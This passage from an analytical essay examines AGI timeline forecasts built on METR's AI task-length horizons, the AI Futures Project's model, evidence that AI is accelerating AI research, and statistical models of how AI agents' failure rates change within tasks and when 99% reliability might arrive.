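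*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends watching for concrete signs of this kind. If AI systems complete multiweek software projects on their own, it advises planners to revise any scenario that assumes AGI is far off. On METR's tasks, AI systems are only about one doubling in task length away from two working weeks.

### Which tasks count?

A model's horizon can vary greatly with the kind of work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that, compared with METR's suite, the 50% horizon is around 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check, and two or three times shorter on randomly selected tasks inside AI companies. A factor of 20 is 4.3 doublings, which take about a year and a half at four months each.

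In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that the gap between benchmarks and real work is much larger. He estimates that the task length at an 80% success rate is about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and nine inside Google, 33 and 41 times shorter than extrapolations of METR's trend. He adds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than in those extrapolations. Part of the gap exists because an expert who knows the field can be up to ten times faster than METR's human testers.

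OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives figures that look more favourable to AI. Between March and October, agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting a METR-style curve to each month's two points gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling every five months. The same curves give an 80% horizon of 13 minutes in March and 16 minutes in October. The data therefore fit both Naam's pessimism and rapid growth in the 50% horizon.

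With two data points a month, the estimate is rough. It suggests that 50% horizons on real research grow almost as fast as those on METR's tasks, but from a much lower level. Going from 2.2 hours to 2,000 hours takes 9.8 doublings, or about four years at five months per doubling.

### The AI Futures Project's model

The most detailed forecasts of this kind come from the AI Futures Project, whose members include Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead. Their AI Futures Model simulates progress at a leading AI company, where AI first automates coding, then research taste (the skill of choosing worthwhile experiments), and finally improves itself faster and faster. The central quantity is effective compute, which counts better algorithms as extra computing power. Computing power and human and AI labour produce better algorithms, which raise effective compute and make AI more useful for further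 research. Running the model many times with different assumptions gives a probability for each arrival date.

The first milestone is an automated coder, AI so good that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median forecast for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the model's first three months. AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026) reports that Lifland's median moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. One reason was faster growth in METR's time horizons, which led them to lower their estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5.

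The model originally used METR's horizons to set the level of effective compute at which the automated coder arrives. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project admitted that this method had huge weaknesses, since it is unclear which horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. The project added two other ways to estimate the level, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers.

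A simple version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is 2 today, that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, and that the level needed for an automated coder is 20. Uplift minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings and puts the automated coder in May 2028. If uplift today were only 1.04, which he treats as roughly a lower bound, the date would be spring 2030.

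The revenue and horizon methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which made him somewhat more confident. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent measurements would be, because he chose the inputs to all three methods. The group acknowledges that its existing views may have influenced the inputs, although its members tried to choose them before looking at the results.

The August update brought the forecasts forward only slightly. Kokotajlo stayed close to the model's date, while Lifland preferred a later one, mainly to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of training data. Halstead thought the model was overconfident, so he lowered the probabilities he got from the model for an automated coder, from 70% to 60% for arrival by January 2030 and from nearly 90% to 80% for arrival by January 2035.

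All these forecasts assume that companies develop AI as fast as is technically feasible. The actual chance of arrival also depends on whether there is a deliberate slowdown. For example, if a forecast gives a 50% chance of arrival by some date, and there is a 30% chance of a slowdown that would delay arrival past that date, the overall chance is 35%.

### Does each doubling get easier?

The AI Futures Project says people disagree strongly about how much the horizon trend curves upwards, which can lead to very different predictions. Each doubling might be easier than the one before, because the longest tasks may need no skills that somewhat shorter ones don't.

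If each doubling takes four months, the seven doublings from 16 to 2,000 hours take 2.3 years. If the first takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, they take 1.7 years. If each later one takes 10% longer, they take 3.1 years. The choice between these curves matters more for higher thresholds. With doublings that shrink by 10%, even infinitely many take only 4/0.1, or 40 months, in total. Every finite threshold is reached within that time, so a forecaster who adopts this curve has almost settled the answer before considering what AI can do today.

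Data up to early 2025 offered little support for such a curve. METR compared several shapes and found that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which also reaches infinity in finite time. It rejected a logistic curve, which would level off, because it had seen no sign of a slowdown. But it pointed out that the early part of a logistic curve looks exponential, so small differences in the data can lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. A good exponential fit therefore can't rule out a later slowdown.

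Naam's criticism applies to all of these curves. If the benchmark measures the wrong kind of work, even the right curve won't predict the date correctly.

### Why the hazard might peak around 2030

Much of the growth in AI training has come from higher spending, which can't grow faster than the economy for long. If the largest training run cost $1 billion in 2026 and the cost tripled every year, it would reach $81 billion in 2030 and $6.6 trillion in 2034, more than Germany's annual economic output. The number of skilled researchers can't keep multiplying either. If AGI hasn't arrived by around 2030, each later year may therefore bring less progress than the years before it.

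In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) expect growth in training computation and human labour to slow, not counting any help from AI. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project gives this slowdown as one reason for the long tail of late dates in its forecast. Halstead's figures imply that the yearly chance of an automated coder is 24% from August 2026 to January 2030 and 13% over the following five years. Some of that fall would occur even without slower growth, because the yearly chance falls over time in any mixture of constant hazards.

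To isolate the effect of growth, suppose nobody knows which task horizon AGI requires. Each of the next 15 doublings has a 5% chance of being the one that produces AGI, and there is a 25% chance that none of them does. At three doublings a year, the hazard is 15% in the first year, 18% in the second and 21% in the third. In the fourth year, it is 27% if growth continues at that rate, 9% if growth slows to one doubling a year, and 55% if AI-assisted research raises growth to six doublings a year.

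*METR Time Horizons*, an essay on METR's January update, predicted that horizon growth would return to a slower pace even sooner, in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) took up a sizeable share of spending on computation. The 3.6 months reported in November shows no such slowdown yet, at least on tasks with checkable answers.

### Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

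The opposing argument is that AI will make up for slower growth in money and people by doing more of the research itself. METR spent about eleven weeks inside Anthropic and published its findings in November 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic's own capabilities index gave a figure of 1.9 times. METR attributed around 80% of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in computing power wasn't the cause.

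METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the following twelve months, but had little confidence in this conclusion. Its index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the gain, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Outsiders can't judge most of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that unreleased models affect the result. From public models alone, one could still argue for a single jump in early 2026 with no lasting change of pace.

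Naam thinks much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its competitors. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Their analysis doesn't establish how much AI contributed. If spending is the main cause, the acceleration should fade when spending growth does, and the argument for a peak around 2030 still holds.

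The AI Futures Project drastically revised its forecasts in response to the METR report. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimate that AI alone has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. (Anthropic's pace was 1.9 times its old level, and attributing 80% of the increase to AI gives 1.72.) They now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. At that point, a company would do better with AI alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put the chance of reaching that point before 2029 at 50%.

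They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. With nearly fourteen months left until then, this implies a hazard of 31% to 60% a year. In the earlier forecast that Ord analysed, Kokotajlo gave a similar milestone only a 28% chance of arriving by January 2029.

Several simple extrapolations support the new dates, giving results from mid-2027 to mid-2028. The group also reran its own model, keeping only simulations that matched a 1.7-fold acceleration in November 2026, and got a median of February 2027 for the superhuman researcher. Also requiring a match to a 1.2-fold acceleration in May moved the median later.

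Those matching simulations were rare. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance (odds below 1 to 24) of so large an acceleration by November. To make it more likely than not, METR's findings would have to be more than 24 times as probable if the acceleration is that large as if it isn't. METR's evidence, which is redacted and gives a range of 1.3 to 3, may not be that strong. The group also thinks its model was wrong in some way, so even the matching simulations may be a poor guide to what happens next.

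In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 slightly below 50%. He warns that small changes in acceleration can move the dates dramatically. If 2027 ends without such a researcher, the pace of progress at that point will matter more for later forecasts than the fact that none arrived that year. If progress is still twice as fast as it used to be, that would suggest the threshold was higher than expected, and the chance for 2028 could remain high. A return to the old pace would be a reason to lower it.

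## How AI agents' chance of failure changes during a task

Forecasts based on METR's time horizon usually predict when AI will succeed half the time on tasks of a given length. Much useful work needs a success rate closer to 99%, and how much longer AI will take to reach that rate depends on how its chance of failure changes during a task. The mathematics is the same as for the arrival of AGI, except that the event is a failure, time is measured in minutes of human work, and an agent that "survives" to the end of a task has completed it. Researchers can observe thousands of these failures, so they can test whether the hazard is constant.

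### A half-life for each agent

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute that a human would need for the task. Its success rate on a task of length t is then

S(t) = 2^(−t/h),

where h is the 50% time horizon, or the agent's half-life. An agent with an even chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Such a curve would arise if tasks consisted of many steps and agents could not recover from a mistake in any of them.

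The half-life also determines the horizon at every other success rate. The horizon for success rate p is the 50% horizon multiplied by ln(p)/ln(0.5), which is 0.32 for 80%, about 1/7 for 90% and 1/69 for 99%. For Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had estimated horizons of 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered the difference from 0.32 to be within the margin of error. He also drew exponential curves over METR's results for six agents and judged, without a formal comparison, that they fitted roughly as well as METR's own curves while using one adjustable parameter instead of two.

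The model fitted people less well. They succeeded on about half of 90-minute tasks. A constant hazard therefore implies 6% success on 12-hour tasks, but people succeeded on more than 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting mistakes, or that the curve might average people of different abilities.

### Do agents fail less as they go on?

Hamilton (2026) fitted Weibull curves to the same kind of data. The shape parameter was below 1 for every AI model, which implies that the hazard falls during a task. It was between about 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for people. Hamilton interpreted this to mean that people who understand a task well enough to get through the first few minutes rarely fail later, while AI agents continue to make random errors. Larger models had lower hazards overall, but their hazards didn't fall faster during a task.

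These results changed Ord's mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), he took 0.6 as a typical shape parameter for AI agents and concluded that they probably don't have a half-life. With this shape, agents succeed more often than a constant hazard would predict on tasks longer than their 50% horizon, and less often on shorter ones. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, the predicted success rate on 24-hour tasks is 35% instead of 25%, but the 99% horizon is 37 seconds instead of ten minutes.

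Researchers can learn little about such extremes from the data. The Weibull curve fitted seven models better than METR's log-logistic curve did, and seven worse. But Ord notes that the Weibull curve's 99% horizon is only a twentieth as long, and he calls horizons at that level "deeply uncertain". Hamilton estimates that researchers would need more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks to compare the curves where failure rates are around 0.01%.

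METR (2026) tested several curves on tasks left out of the fitting and also found that the Weibull and log-logistic curves did about equally well. A log-logistic curve with the same slope for every model did best. A few failures on easy tasks can distort the whole curve. When METR counted Claude Opus 4.6 as succeeding on every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though this change improved its results.

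The human estimate is another reason for caution, because a shape of 0.37 and a 50% horizon of an hour and a half would make people 99% reliable only on tasks that take less than 0.06 seconds. The curve may describe the middle of the data well, but it can't be a good guide to human reliability on short tasks.

### Easy tasks, hard tasks and a misleading average

Hamilton warned that a task's length is hard to separate from its difficulty in the data. Ord had raised a related problem in a footnote to his original proposal, that some tasks may be harder per minute than others. If so, a falling average hazard could be another example of the mixture effect, with the hazard staying constant within each task.

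OpenAI's research tasks show how this could happen. The October success rates were 46% on tasks of two to four hours and 35% on tasks twice as long. If every task had the same constant hazard, the second rate would be the square of the first, or 21%. But suppose half the tasks are easy, with an 83% success rate at the shorter length, and half are hard, with a 9% rate. Doubling the length squares each rate, to 69% and 1%, which average 35%, so the hazard appears to fall even though it is constant within each task.

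Tasks plausibly differ a lot in difficulty. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the software that runs finished models, though these tasks may also differ in length.

Zhao proves that success rates on tasks of different lengths can't distinguish these explanations. In his model, each task has its own difficulty Z, and the agent's chance of completing it is

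exp(−Z(t/s)ᵏ),

where k is the shape of the hazard within a task. The observed success rate at length t is the average of this expression over all difficulties. METR's curve for that average is 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), and Zhao shows that it can arise from any k equal to or greater than β.

For the proof, let u = (t/s)ᵏ. The average of exp(−Zu) must then equal 1/(1 + cu^(β/k)), where c is a constant. If k is at least β, a Mittag-Leffler distribution for Z gives this average. If k is less than β, the required curve is flat at u = 0. Its slope there is minus the average difficulty, so the average difficulty would have to be zero. No task could then fail, which contradicts the curve.

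Differences in difficulty can therefore make a hazard look as if it falls faster than it does, but never more slowly. A curve with β = 0.8 could come from tasks whose hazard falls (shape 0.8), stays constant (shape 1) or rises (shape 2). The same limit applies to Weibull fits, so a fitted shape of 0.6 means only that the shape within tasks is at least 0.6. When Zhao simulated tasks with constant hazards and varied difficulty, the fitted shape was 0.53.

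Hamilton's fits are thus no evidence that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. They don't rule it out either.

### Running the same task twice

Suppose an agent succeeds on half of all one-hour tasks. If it has a 50% chance of success on every task, two runs of the same task will both succeed 25% of the time. If it always solves half the tasks and never solves the others, both runs will succeed 50% of the time. Comparing repeated runs can therefore show differences in difficulty between tasks that the overall success rate does not.

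In Zhao's model, the chance that two independent runs of a task both succeed is the average of exp(−2Z(t/s)ᵏ). Multiplying the cumulative hazard by 2 has the same effect as making the task 2^(1/k) times longer, so

chance of two successes at length t = S(2^(1/k) × t).

If the hazard is constant, an agent's chance of completing a one-hour task in both of two attempts should equal its chance of completing a two-hour task in one attempt. In a Weibull model, the single task with the same chance of success is 3.2 hours long if k = 0.6 (falling hazard) and 1.4 hours long if k = 2 (rising hazard). In any model where the average hazard over a task never rises with the task's length, the single task must be at least two hours long.

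Agents are very consistent when they repeat a task. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that in 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data, the runs either all succeeded or all failed. They would expect about 60% if task length alone determined the chance of success and the runs were independent.

Zhao applied his method to two public releases of METR's data, an older one with 170 tasks and about 41,600 runs and a newer one with 228 tasks and about 24,000 runs. The releases share 155 tasks, so the second is not an independent test. In his main analyses, which covered many models and selections of tasks, no 95% interval for k lay entirely below 1, so he found no evidence of a falling hazard.

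Zhao found some evidence that the hazard rises during a task for the most capable models. In the older release, the intervals for all five models with 50% horizons of at least 100 minutes lay entirely above 1. For example, GPT-5 completed a one-hour task twice in two attempts about as often as it completed a 74-minute task in a single attempt (95% interval: 65 to 87 minutes). With a constant hazard, the longer task would be 120 minutes. Zhao also cites a separate analysis of METR's data by Merlet Echavarría, who found that the 50% horizon for four successes in four attempts was about 2.3 times shorter than for one success in one attempt. A constant hazard would make it four times shorter.

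Runs can also have similar outcomes for reasons unrelated to the difficulty of the task. A server fault could make every run launched the same morning fail. Zhao therefore repeated the analysis with pairs of runs from different batches, and the GPT-5 figures above come from those pairs. But using different batches doesn't remove influences that all batches share. In the older release, a remaining correlation of about 0.57 would make one of the five models consistent with a constant hazard, and his test could not rule out a correlation that high.

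The result is less stable in the newer release. Nine of the ten leading models appear to have rising hazards when Zhao includes all tasks, but none has an interval entirely above 1 when he uses only tasks with measured human times. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more and estimated the rest. Zhao's method also assumes that METR's log-logistic curve is correct. Nguyen and Fithian cast doubt on this assumption. They found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so a tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 adds much less difficulty than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

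Even if k were well established to be above 1, there could be two explanations. Mistakes might compound as an agent works, or longer tasks might require harder thinking from the start. METR never observes the same task at two lengths, so its data can't distinguish between these explanations. To distinguish them, Zhao suggests giving agents progressively longer opening sections of the same task and running each section several times.

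### How much later does 99% reliability arrive?

For predicting dates, the shape of the curve matters more than what causes it. If the horizon at every success rate doubles every four months, an agent's horizon at a higher success rate will reach a given length, such as a week of work, some months after its 50% horizon does. The table shows this delay in months. The last column uses METR's curve with the slope that Zhao fitted to Claude Opus 4.5 in the newer release.

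| Required success rate | Constant hazard | Weibull, shape 0.6 | METR's curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 7 months | 11 months | 10 months |
| 90% | 11 months | 18 months | 16 months |
| 99% | 24 months | 41 months | 33 months |
| 99.9% | 38 months | 63 months | 50 months |

Going from 50% to 99% reliability takes 6.1 doublings with a constant hazard. With a Weibull curve, it takes 6.1 divided by the shape parameter, or 10.2 doublings for a shape of 0.6. The choice of curve therefore changes the date of 99% reliability by almost a year and a half. The choice of AI model matters just as much, since with METR's curve, the slopes for the ten leading models in the newer release imply waits of 26 to 44 months.

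Agents may also have some chance of failing at any task, however short. METR tried a version of its curve with a 0.5% chance of failure on every task. Adding this to the constant-hazard model lengthens the wait for 99% success from 24 months to 28. If the chance were more than 1%, the agent could not reach 99% on tasks of any length, however long its 50% horizon became.

All these waits assume that horizons at high success rates grow as fast as the 50% horizon. METR's data up to early 2025 supported this, with doubling times of 213 days at 80% and 212 days at 50%. Only a constant hazard halves each time the horizons double. With a Weibull shape of 0.6, a 34% reduction in the hazard doubles every horizon. A longer version of *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* mistakenly infers that the hazard halves whatever the shape of the curve.

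More recent evidence is less encouraging. On OpenAI's research tasks, the estimated 80% horizon barely changed between March and October 2026, while the 50% horizon more than doubled. *Towards a science of AI agent reliability* tested agents five times per task on two benchmarks, rewording the instructions each time, and found that over 18 months accuracy had improved substantially but reliability only modestly. If the 99% horizon doubles every seven months instead of every four, it will take 43 months to reach today's 50% horizon with a constant hazard, or 71 months with a shape parameter of 0.6.

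### A typical task or a random one?

The waits in the table are for a random task of a given length. For one particular task, the wait depends on k, the shape within tasks. If k is 2, an agent that now has an even chance of completing the task needs 3.1 more doublings, or about a year, to reach 99%. The average success rate across tasks takes longer to reach 99% because it includes much harder tasks. A company that can tell which tasks its agents handle well could rely on them for those tasks years before they are 99% reliable overall.

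Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, similarly distinguishes a task of average difficulty for its length from a random task of that length. In his model, both have the same 50% horizon, but the 80% horizon is roughly ten times shorter for random tasks, because hard tasks lower the average success rate more than easy ones raise it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, he estimates an 80% horizon of 21 minutes for a task of average difficulty and less than one minute for a random task.

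Moss first said that METR's published 80% horizons were for tasks of average difficulty and therefore far too long. METR researchers replied that their curves already average over all the tasks in the data. Moss withdrew that description but still doubted that METR's figures were right for random tasks. One of the researchers, who had built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's, suspected that Moss had mistaken errors in the estimated human times for real differences in difficulty.

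The disagreement affects dates by a year or two. If horizons grow exponentially, Moss's model predicts an 80% success rate on month-long tasks in February 2029 for tasks of average difficulty and October 2030 for random ones. If growth accelerates, the dates are February 2028 and January 2029. (His summary says the difference is no more than about a year, but his own exponential forecast makes it 20 months.)

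Moss mainly argues that METR's data can't show which kind of growth to expect. He fitted an exponential curve, two accelerating curves and one that levels off, and all four matched past results about equally well. The mean date for reaching a 50% success rate on tasks that take a person 125 years is July 2032 under the exponential curve and December 2029 under one of the accelerating curves. The curve that levels off almost never reaches that success rate on such tasks. Better measurements of how agents fail within tasks would not reduce this uncertainty.

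### AGI has no second run

The shape of agents' failure curves does not imply a particular shape for the yearly chance of AGI. An agent's hazard is its chance of failing during a minute of work, which need not change in the same way as researchers' chance of succeeding during a year. A falling hazard is hard to tell from a mixture in both cases, but it is harder for AGI because nobody can rerun the history of AI research to see whether AGI arrives at a similar time.

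Records of past inventions can't replace those runs, because Davidson's reference classes correspond to different tasks, not to repeated attempts at the same one. If the yearly chance of success seemed to fall across many inventions, that might be because the easy ones arrived first.

A forecaster who will observe only whether AGI has arrived doesn't need to know which explanation is right. Two models with the same survival curve give the same probability for every date, and those probabilities stay equal after any number of years without AGI.

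Two forecasters with the same yearly chance can respond differently to other evidence. In the earlier even mixture of 0% and 4%, the forecaster's yearly chance is down to 0.5% after fifty years without AGI. If they then learned that AGI was possible, it would jump to 4%. A forecaster who already believed that AGI was possible, but that its yearly chance had really fallen to 0.5%, would stay at 0.5%.
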